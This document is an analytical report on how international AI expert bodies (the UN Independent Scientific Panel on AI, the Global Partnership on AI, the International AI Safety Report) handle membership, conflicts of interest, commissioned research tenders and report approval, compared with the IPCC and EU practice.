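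The group's 30 members worked in 17 countries, a list that closely follows the Partnership's membership. Each of the 14 founding countries had at least one expert, and together they had 27. The other three worked in Argentina, the Netherlands and Sweden, the last two of which were covered by the EU's membership. No member worked in Africa. The group wrote that it needed more countries, especially from the Global South.

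The UN counts nationality instead, which doesn't show where people work. Eight of the 40 members hold posts at American universities, but only two of them are American. The others are nationals of Iran, Italy, Latvia, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Of the eight African nationals, at least four are professors in Europe or North America. They can still judge African conditions well. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg who co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But researchers who work under the same funding rules and read the same journals may agree more easily than one would expect from a group with 37 nationalities.

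Categorizing members is also difficult because many experts fit several categories. Silvio Savarese, for example, is chief scientist at the software company Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. A sponsor could accurately count him as a scientist to make the group look academic, or as industry to show links with business. The UN could be selective, since it took about one in 65 of the 2,600 candidates, but these figures don't show how many candidates were qualified.

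### Testing the word "independent"

The UN describes the Panel as independent of every government, company and institution, including the UN. But Oweke notes that four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Savarese works for Salesforce. Oweke adds that some of these firms face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

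The total rises to 11 of the 40 if it includes other business ties. Neznamov works for Sberbank, and the biographies of six more members mention companies they founded or run. Jian Wang, for example, founded Alibaba Cloud, part of one of China's largest technology groups. A share in a small start-up is a weaker interest than a salary from Google, however.

Members still have such interests when they serve "in a personal capacity", which means that their employers may not instruct them how to argue. Members may still wonder how their employer will react, or share its outlook because they have worked there for years. The Panel therefore depends on its rules for disclosing and managing interests.

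The resolution's disclosure rules are strict and cover financial, professional and personal interests. Kahl writes that the UN assessed the declarations before nomination and, where necessary, agreed on measures such as recusal (keeping a member out of a discussion). But according to Tucker and colleagues, the preliminary report contained no declarations by individual members. It named the Panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not give the amount or conditions of each contribution.

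Ahmed (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, September 2026) reported in Byline Times that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper's investigation. This is compatible with Kahl's account, because officials can agree on a recusal only after identifying a possible conflict.

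How serious such ties are depends partly on whether the money went to a member's salary, a laboratory or a charity that the member advises. The direction of any bias is also not obvious, because a donor who once financed an AI company may hold shares in it and want it to prosper, or may have become one of its critics and want stricter control. The declarations are unpublished, so readers cannot check any of this or see who stepped aside from which discussion.

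The co-chairs had spoken about the Panel's independence before the article appeared. Ressa told the Assembly in June that members felt the pull of governments and of "a heavily industry-funded field", and said, "We have held the line". Bengio described the Panel as independent of any company, government or institution. Both assurances may well be true, but they come from the people whose independence is in question.

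Kahl's essay shows how complicated this becomes for Bengio, who holds many appointments. He sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British government programme that funds research into controlling AI. The programme awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, for a project he leads. The government said that the board has no part in choosing grants and that the money goes to the organisation, not to Bengio personally. It did not answer a question in the House of Lords about which interests the board members had declared. Kahl argues that each institution checks its own decision and may assume that somebody else has looked at how the roles fit together. He makes no accusation against Bengio.

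### How other bodies handle conflicts

The European Commission's (2025) regulation requires experts on the EU's scientific panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The UN Panel has no such rule, and its four members at American technology companies would presumably not qualify for the EU panel. EU experts must also declare interests that others might reasonably see as compromising, including relevant circumstances of close family. These declarations are public, and experts must update them whenever circumstances change. The stricter rule suits the EU panel because its advice can help officials act against a particular company.

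The Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted this standard to cover appearances too. Its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) argued that the EU should avoid "any appearance of conflict of interest". The IPCC (2024) similarly asks whether a reasonable person might dismiss its work because of someone's conflict. It applies this test to co-chairs as well as authors, but adds that a potential conflict is not automatically a real one.

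Scientific bodies differ on who can see experts' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes them in a searchable database, while the World Health Organization discloses them before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues, who make this comparison, want the UN Panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee that can order recusals.

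The case for confidentiality is that some good candidates will not want strangers to read about their investments or their spouse's job, and that a competent committee can judge a conflict without publishing the details. But this works only if outsiders trust the committee, and the UN Panel has not yet named one. Publication also benefits the members. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report however competent its panel is, and members cannot easily rebut an allegation about disclosures that outsiders cannot read.

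### Why include people from industry at all

Excluding company staff is the simplest way to avoid company influence, but companies hold much of the knowledge an expert group needs. Ressa said in July that private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025. She also said that only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and that everyone else gets what the developers choose to share. Somebody who has trained a large model can tell colleagues when a published test result is misleading, or what to ask a company.

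Exclusion would also reduce industry influence less than it might seem to. Much academic research on AI depends on industry money, so a panel made up only of professors would still have links to companies. Removing four members would not change the Panel's reliance on evidence from industry either. Tucker and colleagues criticise the Panel for relying heavily on developers' test results while warning that developers assess their own systems.

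While governments were still negotiating, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed, as a compromise, that each working group could include up to three specialists with ties to industry and that separate advisory councils would represent companies and civil society. With today's seven working groups, that would have allowed up to 21 such specialists. The governments instead limited each company to two members and set no limit for the industry as a whole.

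Four industry members out of 40 looks modest by comparison, but because the Panel works by consensus, a few determined members can have far more influence than their number suggests. There is no evidence that these four have used their position this way. The appointments only partly support the argument that industry members bring inside knowledge, since none of the 40 works for OpenAI or Anthropic. On balance, the case for including a few industry members is good, provided that they stay out of passages about their own employers and that readers can see that they did.

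### The missing campaigners and trade unionists

Critics often complain that expert groups have too few members from civil society, meaning charities, campaign groups, trade unions and other organisations outside government and business. The Partnership's own figures support this complaint. Non-profits had 13 per cent of the seats in the Responsible AI group in 2020. Civil society and trade unions together had 10 per cent in the 2023 experts' plenary, less than half of industry's share.

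The Partnership knew about the problem. In 2020 the Responsible AI group wrote that "a better balance should be achieved in coming months and years", and the plenary's 2023 report used almost the same words. In both reports, the Partnership also promised to work on increasing the proportion of women, which was 40 per cent in the first and 33 per cent in the second. The first report's figures cover a single working group and the second's cover all the experts, so they do not prove that the situation got worse, though they suggest that nobody had a plan to improve it.

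There is less evidence for the UN Panel. The UN states that members come from civil society, among other backgrounds, but gives no number. None of the biographies mentions a trade union. The clearest example of a charity employee is Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer of the global health organisation PATH. Some academics on the Panel, such as Sonia Livingstone, an authority on children's rights, know campaigners' concerns well, but studying a group of people does not make them accountable to it.

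There is a case for including trade unionists on a scientific panel, because its members decide which subjects deserve attention as well as whether studies are sound. A union official might give the surveillance of warehouse workers higher priority than a computer scientist would. If the panel only judged studies, training in research would matter more than whom a member represents. The case for civil society members is stronger still in groups that recommend policy, because they weigh one group's losses against another's gains.

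Pay may explain part of the gap. Membership of the UN Panel is unpaid, and most members attended two or three meetings a week while drafting the first report. A professor or a Microsoft researcher draws a salary during those hours, but a small charity whose employee joins the panel loses much of that person's working week. The European Commission decided that its own scientific panel should receive "adequate remuneration". In resolution 79/325, governments encouraged donors to pay for travel by participants from developing countries, but did not ask them to pay for anyone's time.

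## Commissioning outside research by tender

Expert working groups often commission research by tender because most of their members are unpaid. Members can read and judge a study in an evening, but collecting the evidence for one takes weeks of full-time work.

The Responsible AI group used a tender for its first project, the review of existing efforts to make AI responsible. It hired The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, which produced *Areas for future action in responsible AI* (2025, the year the OECD reposted it). In their foreword to the study, Bengio and Chatila wrote that the group hired outside help because there were a great many initiatives and limited time to analyse them.

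A contractor also has obligations that a volunteer does not, and a firm that misses a deadline may not get paid. But tendering takes up some of the members' time that it is supposed to save, because they have to write the brief, read the bids and comment on drafts.

### From terms of reference to acceptance

The group starts by writing the terms of reference, which state what the contractor must do, by when and for whom. The members have most control at this point, since bidders will price little beyond the work specified. Public funders also use the terms of reference to set legal conditions. For example, Canada's International Development Research Centre sought an evaluator for an AI programme in Africa, and the contents page of its *AI4D Africa mid term evaluation* (2023) lists sections on conflicts of interest, bidders' costs and governing law.

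The next step is a public call with a deadline. CEIMIA, the Montreal support centre, handled this stage well in 2025, and although it was hiring a communications agency rather than a research team, the steps are the same. Its *Appel d'offres pour les services d'une agence créatives 2025-2026* (2025) set a ceiling of C$125,000 and gave bidders 36 days. CEIMIA refused to meet any bidders before the deadline and published its answers to their questions for all of them to read. When one bidder noticed that the call gave two different deadlines, CEIMIA corrected the mistake and gave everyone two more weeks.

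A panel then scores the bids, ideally against weights it set before opening them. CEIMIA published weights of 20 per cent each for the agency's general skills and its knowledge of the sector, 15 per cent each for its way of working and its command of French and English, and 10 per cent each for its flexibility, its experience of complex organisations and its respect for the budget. It also said that it would not automatically take the lowest bid. A low weight for price makes sense for research too, because a cheap study that nobody trusts wastes the experts' time as well as the money. It also leaves more to the panel's judgement, which is a good reason to publish the weights.

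After awarding the contract, the group supervises the work. Without enough contact with the experts, the contractor may competently answer the wrong question, but too much intervention may lead it to write what they already think. The group compares the finished report with the terms of reference and accepts it, asks for corrections or rejects it. By accepting a report, the members confirm that the contractor has done the job, even if they disagree with some of the conclusions.

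### The Responsible AI group's tender of 2020

The Responsible AI group and its pandemic subgroup both held tenders that autumn. The group's report to the Montreal summit and the Partnership's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020) give most of the dates.

| Step | Responsible AI group | Pandemic subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Members agree on the project | 25 August | 20 August |
| Call opens | By 10 September | By 10 September |
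| Bids due | 20 September (nine received) | 29 September (five received) |
| Panel evaluates bids | 24 and 28 September | 5 October |
| Winner | The Future Society | The Future Society |
| Work starts | 2 October | 7 October |
| Members see first results | 27 October (full draft) | 20 October |
| Members see near-final report | 16 November | 18 November |
| Delivery | 23 November | 23 November |
| Days from selection to delivery | 56 | 49 |

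Bengio and Chatila included the Responsible AI group's call in their post introducing the group on the OECD's website. News of the call then spread through professional networks, and on 10 September the Operations Research Society of New Zealand (ORSNZ) passed on both calls in *Two Funded Reviews of AI Initiatives* (2020).

Nine members, including Chatila, volunteered for a steering committee that evaluated the bids and then supervised the winner. They held their first evaluation round four days after the deadline and chose The Future Society in the second, on 28 September. The committee and The Future Society agreed on the objectives and work plan at the kick-off meeting on 2 October. The Future Society presented the plan to the whole group on 5 October, and the steering committee discussed early versions of the report on 12 and 22 October.

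The full draft arrived on 27 October, 25 days after work started. In early November the contractor held three sessions in different time zones so that members around the world could ask questions, and the steering committee met twice more to debate the final recommendations. The Future Society counted more than 400 comments on its online documents and delivered the report to CEIMIA on 23 November.

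Bengio and Chatila set out the tasks and the deadline in their post, but gave no price or scoring criteria. They referred bidders to separate terms of reference, which may have contained both. The group's members described the procedure in detail in their report, but left out the contract's value, the scores and the names of the eight losing bidders. Readers cannot tell from these two documents whether the study was good value or how close the competition was.

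### How the contractor reached its shortlist

The Future Society's team of eight started with inventories of AI principles that academics had published, then added its own earlier research, the group's background papers and suggestions from the group's members. It counted almost any deliberate attempt to change how people behave as an initiative, so a law, a conference and a software tool could all qualify. By 11 November the catalogue contained 214 initiatives from 38 countries and regions.

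To find the most promising ones, The Future Society used a points system:

- Each initiative could earn up to five points for its potential to contribute to the Partnership's goals and up to five for diversity and inclusiveness. The 64 that reached seven points out of ten stayed in.
- The team then researched those 64 more closely and scored them again on the same two criteria, plus effectiveness and maturity. Thirty-five earned more than 15 points out of 20.
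- Five of these closely resembled a higher-scoring initiative, so the team removed them. This left 30.

The team considered effectiveness only after dropping more than two-thirds of the catalogue, so the process favoured fit with the Partnership over effectiveness. This was understandable, because most of the initiatives were too young to have produced results and the team had to judge them mainly by their resources and activities.

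The team also checked whether its two rounds of scores agreed. The correlation was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and the team took this as a sign that the first round was valid. This is weak support, because the two rounds shared two criteria, which would produce some agreement anyway. However, only initiatives that passed the first round received a second score, and leaving out low scorers tends to reduce a correlation. The correlation also doesn't measure how many good initiatives the first round excluded.

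The Future Society acknowledged other weaknesses. Over 58 per cent of the initiatives came from Europe and North America and only 1.4 per cent, or three projects, from Africa. It attributed such gaps partly to the languages and backgrounds of the people involved. Because of the deadline, it had only a few days to update the catalogue before scoring began. It sent a questionnaire to the 30 shortlisted initiatives, and 25 replied, so part of the evidence about them came from the people who ran them.

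The study ended with nine recommendations. The contractor advised the group to concentrate on urgent global problems, agree on ways to measure results, help governments and existing projects work together, and bring in people whom earlier projects had left out.

### Helping the group or steering it

The Future Society wrote that its recommendations "may steer the future agenda" of the group, and they appeared to do so. The group finished its own report about a week after receiving the study, which it called "extremely useful", and explicitly accepted four of the nine recommendations. It agreed to create committees on pressing problems and another on governance, to spread good practice on diversity, and to work with international organisations to hear from marginalised groups. It decided on five committees, all of which The Future Society had recommended: drug discovery and open science, climate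 change, education, social media, and governance.

According to the group's timeline, the co-chairs suggested internal committees to the members on 5 October, three days after the contractor started work. They invited members to join the five committees on 8 November, more than two weeks before the contractor delivered its report. They based the list of committees on the members' discussions and the contractor's preliminary advice. The Future Society itself credits the group with choosing the four themes other than governance. The two reports share an example, AI that would make renewable energy "as productive as traditional hydrocarbon suppliers", so one side evidently took it from the other.

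The dates suggest that the group influenced the contractor at least as much as the contractor influenced it. The co-chairs wrote in their foreword that The Future Society "acted independently from the working group" while consulting its members. "Independently" seems too strong, since the steering committee had debated the study's recommendations at two meetings.

A client and a contractor have good reasons to talk. Volunteers work on what interests them, so a report that ignored the members' preferences would probably have led to nothing. The members also did not accept everything, and left the proposals for a common measurement system and a shared method of impact assessment off their list of the most relevant advice, although the governance committee's brief covered some of the same topics.

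Readers may mistake such a report for outside confirmation. A minister who reads an independent study recommending five committees may not realise that the idea came partly from the people who will sit on them. The study also gives little basis for preferring these themes to others. The Future Society proposed four tests for choosing a theme (impact, urgency, feasibility and relevance to the Partnership) and said that the chosen themes met them. It scored dozens of initiatives in detail but published no scores for the themes.

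On balance, the contractor helped the group more than it steered it. Its main contribution was the catalogue of what already existed. The group later narrowed its agenda. According to the Partnership's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021), after discussions with the Partnership's steering committee and council, the group gave priority to two projects in 2021, on climate and social media, and pursued drug discovery with the pandemic subgroup. Education and governance were not among that year's projects.

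### Short deadlines in a small field

Bidders for the Responsible AI study had between 10 and 19 days, depending on when in early September the call appeared. A university that has to find partners, estimate staff costs and get its legal office to sign would struggle to meet that deadline. The Future Society had mapped AI initiatives before and could reuse that work, which gave it an advantage in the competition and helped it finish in 56 days. The call still drew nine bids, which is a respectable number. The pandemic subgroup gave bidders nine more days and received only five bids, though its subject was narrower.

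Deadlines stayed short after the launch year, so the rush of that year does not fully explain them. In 2021 the pandemic experts wanted a consultant to update their catalogue. The terms of reference linked in ORSNZ's *Consultancy Opportunity with the Global Partnership for AI (GPAI)* (2021) have the date 31 May in their file name, and bids were due on 18 June. In 2023 the University of Vienna's *Call for Proposals* (2023) advertised a research project for the Partnership on 25 April, with an already extended deadline of 7 May.

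Another risk is dependence on one supplier. The pandemic subgroup chose The Future Society a week after the Responsible AI group had. The two evaluation panels shared no members, so their agreement is some evidence that the winning proposals were good. The Future Society could also use a similar method for both studies. But it had to deliver them on the same day, and its view of what mattered went into both groups' plans.

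In the 48 hours after delivery, the pandemic subgroup asked its 21 members to rate each recommendation from 1 to 5 in an online survey. The subgroup's report gives the number of replies as 12 in one place and 13 in another. Based on the ratings, the subgroup put three proposals first: common rules for health data, public education about tools such as contact-tracing apps, and direct support for projects that could bring quick relief. A survey can include the views of members who say little in meetings, but about four in ten members did not answer this one.

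Some people also held more than one role. Nicolas Miailhe, The Future Society's co-founder and president, was research director of the 2020 study. In 2021 the Partnership listed him as an observer of the Responsible AI group and as co-leader, with Chatila, of its climate project. Chatila had sat on the panel that chose The Future Society. The notice *GPAI’s Responsible AI Working Group work in 2021* (2021) named the two men as leaders and advertised a consultancy for their project, with bids due on 18 June.

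None of this shows misconduct. The group produced the climate roadmap with two other organisations, Climate Change AI and the Centre for AI and Climate, and its 2021 report thanks their staff for the work. Few people know the subject well, so some of them will be contractors one year and project leaders the next. But a project leader may help write the terms of reference or judge the bids, so a group needs a rule, before the call opens, about whether that person's organisation may compete.

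Similar ties appear in the shortlist of 30 initiatives. One of them, Artificial Intelligence Against Modern Slavery, uses AI to analyse companies' statements about forced labour in their supply chains. The Future Society openly listed itself as one of the organisations behind it. At least five others came from bodies where members or observers of the group worked: IBM, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, AI Commons, the OECD and UNESCO. Francesca Rossi of IBM Research also belonged to the committee that supervised the study.

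The Future Society's description of the scoring does not explain how it dealt with projects connected to itself or to its client. It could easily have marked them in the table or had someone without a connection score them. Some connections were hard to avoid, since it would have been odd to leave the OECD's AI principles off such a list, and people who know a field well have often helped to build it.

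Both groups reported open competition, a panel of several experts, regular supervision and a chance for all members to comment. These safeguards protect a study's quality better than its independence. Neither group's report states whether panel members declared ties to bidders.

### Longer studies after 2020

The Partnership's data governance group gave its contractors more time and a narrower task. *An update on GPAI's Data Governance Working Group* describes two tenders the group held in 2021. One was on data trusts, institutions that would let people and communities share data while keeping control over its use. The other was on data justice, which the group defined as fairness in how data makes people visible, represents them and affects their treatment.

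The data justice contractor had to review the literature, identify gaps and write preliminary guides for policymakers, developers and communities that AI systems marginalise. The group wanted a research agenda for the subject, but it did not ask the contractor to recommend the group's next steps. It already planned to try out the guidance in 2022. The data trusts tender had two parts, on good practice and on legislation. Organisations could bid for either or both, so a small institute with legal expertise could bid for the legislation part alone.

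The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, carried out the data justice study. It presented an interim report in November 2021, five months after bids closed. The institute's *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2021) states in its opening pages that the Partnership's experts commissioned it, but that it does not necessarily reflect the views of their organisations, the Partnership or the OECD.

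Before the interim report appeared, the institute also sought its own research partners, with applications due on 6 October 2021. By March 2023 the project had a series of short documentaries and 12 partners testing its ideas, according to AIhub's *Advancing data justice research and practice project* (2023). The partnerships let communities around the world take part in the research, which a 56-day desk study could not have done. They also put another organisation between the experts and some of the people doing the work, which makes supervision harder.

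The people and institutions involved here were also closely connected. Alison Gillwald co-led the data justice project for the Partnership and was executive director of Research ICT Africa, a think tank. Research ICT Africa's *Call for research proposals on data justice* (2021) advertised the Turing Institute's search for partners and disclosed her role. The British government had also funded CEIMIA's work on data justice and data trusts, and the Turing Institute is British. The institute was an obvious candidate in any case, and advertising a call is not the same as bidding for it. Published scores would help outsiders see that such links made no difference.

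A steering group under Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, guided the 2023 project on how existing ideas about rights in data apply to generative AI. The results include a report on copyright and data protection in the European Law Institute's *GPAI Project on Co-generated Data*. A question like this suits a tender because answering it takes specialist lawyers for a limited period, and most working groups have only one or two.

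### Grants, staff and volunteer authors

A group that needs research can award grants instead of holding a tender, which gives researchers more freedom to choose their question. In August 2020, a month before the Partnership's first calls, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Call for proposals* (2020) offered at least four grants of £10,000 each for projects on racial justice in AI ethics. The institute wanted perspectives that the field had overlooked, which nobody can specify in advance. But grant holders may produce excellent work that does not answer a minister's question.

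Some funding calls combine the two approaches. In *Humanitarian action and responsible artificial intelligence (AI)*, the British government specified what it wanted, including a framework for the responsible use of AI in humanitarian work, but accepted only non-profit applicants. This restriction removes the profit motive, but applicants still have an interest in winning the next grant. It would not have changed the outcome in 2020, since The Future Society is also a non-profit.

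A support centre's own staff can also do research. They remember what the last project found, and the group can redirect them without changing a contract. This is especially useful for catalogues, which go out of date quickly. The pandemic subgroup received its catalogue in November 2020, and by the following June it was looking for a consultant to update it. An employee could have kept it current. But a centre has to pay its staff between projects, and it cannot employ a specialist in every subject. The Future Society's acknowledgements list four people from CEIMIA, half as many as its own team, so the centre could hardly have done both studies itself that autumn.

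Organisations also hire individual consultants. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open software and data for development, did so in 2026 to shortlist AI tools and write guidelines for their adopters (*Digital Public Goods for AI (DPG4AI) Narrative, Adopter Guidelines and Shortlist (Consultancy)*). This is simpler than hiring an organisation, but the result may depend heavily on one person's judgement.

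Finally, the experts can write the report themselves. The committee for the Responsible AI group's social media project did this in 2021, when it reported on recommender systems, the software that decides which posts a user sees. It reviewed studies of whether these systems lead people towards harmful content, and found that researchers outside the companies could not test cause and effect properly. It proposed that governments ask companies to run the necessary experiments on their own platforms, and the New Zealand government invited one company to take part. A contractor new to the subject would probably not have achieved this much in two months.

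Volunteer authors also have interests. According to the Partnership's 2021 report, the project worked with the universities of Otago and Auckland, which employed two of its three leaders, Alistair Knott and Kate Hannah. The universities did not have to compete for that role. Experts who write their own reports tend to recommend more of the research they already do, and the group has no contract that would let it ask for something else.

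A tender works best for a laborious job with a clear endpoint, such as a catalogue, a survey of laws or a review of published studies. It is least suitable for deciding what the group should do next, because the members know better than a contractor what they are willing to work on and should take responsibility for the choice.

### Checks for judging a tender

Somebody who wants to know how far to trust a commissioned study can start with the papers from the tender:

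- **The brief.** See whether the terms of reference ask for evidence or for a plan. If the contractor recommends further work, find out whether it may bid for that work.
- **The bidding period.** Count the days between publication and deadline. Under three weeks favours organisations that already have most of the answer.
- **Price and scoring.** Look for a budget ceiling, the weights and the number of bids. If the winner's score is public as well, outsiders can judge how clear the decision was.
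- **The panel.** Compare the names of the people who scored the bids with the contractor's staff, partners and earlier clients. Any declarations of interest should predate the scoring.
- **Drafts.** Compare the date of the group's decisions with the date of the report that is supposed to justify them. A list of the changes that members asked for is better evidence of independence than a sentence in the foreword.
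- **The contractor's own projects.** Search the report for the contractor's name, and for the employers of the people who supervised it.
- **Upkeep.** Check who will maintain a database or catalogue after the last payment, and with what money.
- **The reader.** Ask which official wanted the study. In 2025 CEIMIA told bidders that its experts produced many reports for governments each year and that it did not know how much anyone consulted them.

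## Writing, approving and publishing the reports

Once an expert working group has its evidence, some people write the report, others check it, and someone decides whether to publish it. The last decision affects the text most, because a government that can block a report will bargain over its wording. A government without that power will probably get franker advice, but it can also say that it never agreed to the advice.

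Readers also need to know whose opinion they are reading, because a statement carries different weight depending on whether one professor believes it, 40 experts have agreed on it, or governments have approved it. The table compares four procedures and the UN Panel's first report.

| | Who drafts | Who comments | Who can stop publication | Whose view it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership, 2020–2024 | Experts, helped by the support centres | Mainly other experts | The experts | The experts involved, personally |
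| Partnership, since 2024 | The secretariat, with experts | Governments and observers | Any member government | A text that all members have approved |
| International AI Safety Report | A chair and about 30 writers | Government nominees, senior researchers, companies, civil society | The chair | A summary of research, not necessarily anyone's opinion |
| IPCC summary for policymakers | Scientists | Other scientists and governments | In practice, any determined government | Scientists and governments together |
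| UN Panel, July 2026 | The members, with UN drafting staff | The members | The members | A "broad consensus" of 40 people |

### Experts who publish in their own name

From 2020 to 2024, each of the Partnership's working groups described its own projects and recommendations, and the experts' plenary drew on these for an annual report to governments. In 2022, an editorial committee compiled the text with advice from the Montreal and Paris support centres, according to the Partnership's annual report for that year.

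The working groups appear to have cleared their own reports for publication, since the experts alone took responsibility for the content. A disclaimer on the first page of the 2022 annual report describes it as the personal opinions of the experts involved, which their employers, the Partnership and its members do not necessarily share. A further sentence dissociates the OECD from the report as well. Under the 2022 terms, governments approved the list of projects, but they did not control the findings.

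In 2020 the Responsible AI group finished its report about a week after its contractor delivered the study it was based on, which left no time for outside review. Even the 2022 report could have benefited from another reader, since its foreword dates Trudeau and Macron's launch of the Partnership to 2018, two years too early.

The experts could also speak plainly to their sponsors. Joanna Shields, the British peer who chaired the experts' plenary until late 2022, wrote in the foreword that the Partnership needed to trust its experts and "listen to them". The experts' main recommendation, ahead of any about AI itself, was that governments take steps in 2023 to strengthen their relationship with the experts. Officials negotiating a joint text would probably have removed both remarks.

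The same experts were much more cautious on policy. They advised governments to consider "the merits of either a formal AI regulation framework or industry guidelines", which rules out almost nothing. Four groups with very different members had to agree on the same summary, and experts who need one another's agreement can make a text vague even when governments don't intervene.

The weak point was government commitment. After two years of reports, the experts were still looking for governments that would take up the work. They asked members to review the projects planned for 2023 and adopt some of them, by joining a project's steering group or helping to expand it.

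### Governments that approve every report

The governments took control of the text in 2024. In the merger plan of that June, the Partnership set out the following route for a written report:

1. The secretariat at the OECD drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. A steering group comments on the outline. It includes some of the member governments, the support centres, the co-chairs of the expert groups, and representatives of business, civil society and trade unions.
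3. The members' plenary comments on the revised outline.
4. The secretariat writes the full text in consultation with the experts.
5. The members' plenary either comments again or approves and declassifies the text, by consensus.
6. The secretariat publishes it on a website hosted by the OECD, with the logos of both organisations.

All members see both the outline and the finished text, and any one of them can hold up publication. Experts who expect an objection to a point have a good reason to leave it out of the outline. The resulting loss of candour is hard to measure because the published reports don't show what was left out.

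In return, members will find it harder to disown a report they have approved. Under the plan, the secretariat should make sure members feel ownership of the results, which the experts failed to achieve in 2022.

The procedure is slower but still workable. The members' plenary meets at least twice a year and receives its documents three weeks before each meeting. If it discusses an outline at one meeting and approves the text at the next, about six months may pass between the two. Members can also approve a text in writing between meetings.

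The rules are looser for other outputs. The secretariat consults members on a proposed database before publishing it, but the plan does not require a formal vote to declassify it. The secretariat only has to inform members about a workshop. A group with awkward findings may therefore find it easier to publish the data than a report interpreting them.

Experts can also publish outside this route, under the affiliated brand that the support centres use. Members have three weeks to comment on the proposal and the use of the brand. They do not comment on the finished text, and the plan gives them no veto. Work published this way does not have the governments' approval.

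This is a sensible compromise in principle because it lets governments endorse some texts without silencing the experts on everything else. It protects candour only if experts use it to publish conclusions that the members' plenary would not approve. The plan's examples are a laboratory, an incubator and an academy, so the arrangement seems intended more for prototypes and training than for criticism. Readers may also miss the difference between two related logos and mistake an affiliated paper for government policy.

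### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, asked for the International AI Safety Report in November 2023 but left its content to the writers. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the review of the second edition. Specialists read early drafts of the parts they knew about. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to an advisory panel of people nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate.

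The advisory panel may give "technical feedback only". A nominee can tell the writers that a figure is wrong, but cannot make them delete a finding because it embarrasses a ministry. The same applies to the 18 companies that reviewed the draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the report assesses. They can point out mistakes about their own systems that outsiders would miss, but the writers are free to ignore their comments.

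The review was not entirely external. At least five of the roughly 30 civil society reviewers, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had staff on the writing team. Another reviewer listed as civil society, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's software industry.

According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it, yet Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for it. The writers presumably mean that they are summarising research, not stating their own opinions. But summarising involves choosing which studies to stress, so a reader can reasonably treat the text as the judgement of Bengio and the lead writers.

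The British government has no power over the wording, but it owns the copyright, and nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for its AI Security Institute. The other five work for Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued the first of two short updates that October, writing that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". Eighteen people wrote the update, a little over half the number who worked on the next full edition. It covered only new AI capabilities and their implications for a few risks. For example, the best systems could complete software tasks with a 50% success rate that would take a person more than two hours, a length that had risen from 18 minutes within a year. A second update, on technical safeguards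 and risk management, followed in November.

The full second edition appeared in February 2026, in time for a summit in India. Bengio and the other writers made it narrower than the first, dropping bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel's work. They also added scenarios and forecasts based on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, because policymakers had to plan for several possible futures.

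Even on this timetable, the reports can fall behind the technology. The October update reported that the best models answered about 26 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across more than 100 fields. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. An official who relied on the update a year later would have badly underestimated the technology.

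The report can be written faster and more candidly because it doesn't commit governments to anything. Ministers from Britain and India wrote warm forewords, but these don't oblige anyone to act. The advisory panel's published list of nominating countries, which includes China but not the United States, gives some idea of which governments are paying attention.

### The IPCC's line-by-line approval

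The IPCC gives governments far more power, but they approve only the summary for policymakers line by line. They "accept" the full report, which can run to thousands of pages, as comprehensive and balanced without negotiating its wording.

Governments begin an IPCC report by agreeing on an outline. They and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected officers choose the authors. The authors write a first draft for other experts to review and a second for both experts and governments. Governments comment once more on the summary before their delegates meet the authors to approve it. The delegates go through it sentence by sentence, and the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying report. In 2021 the meeting to approve the summary of the report on the physical science of climate change took nearly two weeks.

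The authors' right to refuse protects the accuracy of the summary's remaining text, but it does less to stop governments from removing material. In 2014 delegates removed charts from the summary on cutting emissions because they grouped countries by income, which some governments feared would affect negotiations over who should cut most. The material stayed in the longer report, where few ministers would see it. Tucker and colleagues consider this government approval, not money, the most serious problem for the IPCC's independence.

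A delegate who has argued over every sentence of a report knows the text well, and the minister at home cannot easily dismiss it as the work of activists. None of the AI reports has comparable government backing.

The main reason not to copy the IPCC's procedure for AI is that it takes too long. At the IPCC's pace of six to seven years, a study begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would appear in 2028 or 2029. Having governments approve only a short summary would save some time, but they would still bargain over it, and they disagree at least as much about AI as about the climate.

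A better arrangement would probably give governments a say over the questions, let the experts publish their own answers, and require governments to reply in writing by a fixed date. Ministers would then have to take a position but could not edit the evidence. The Partnership had the first two parts before 2024, but it never required governments to reply.

### The UN Panel's first report

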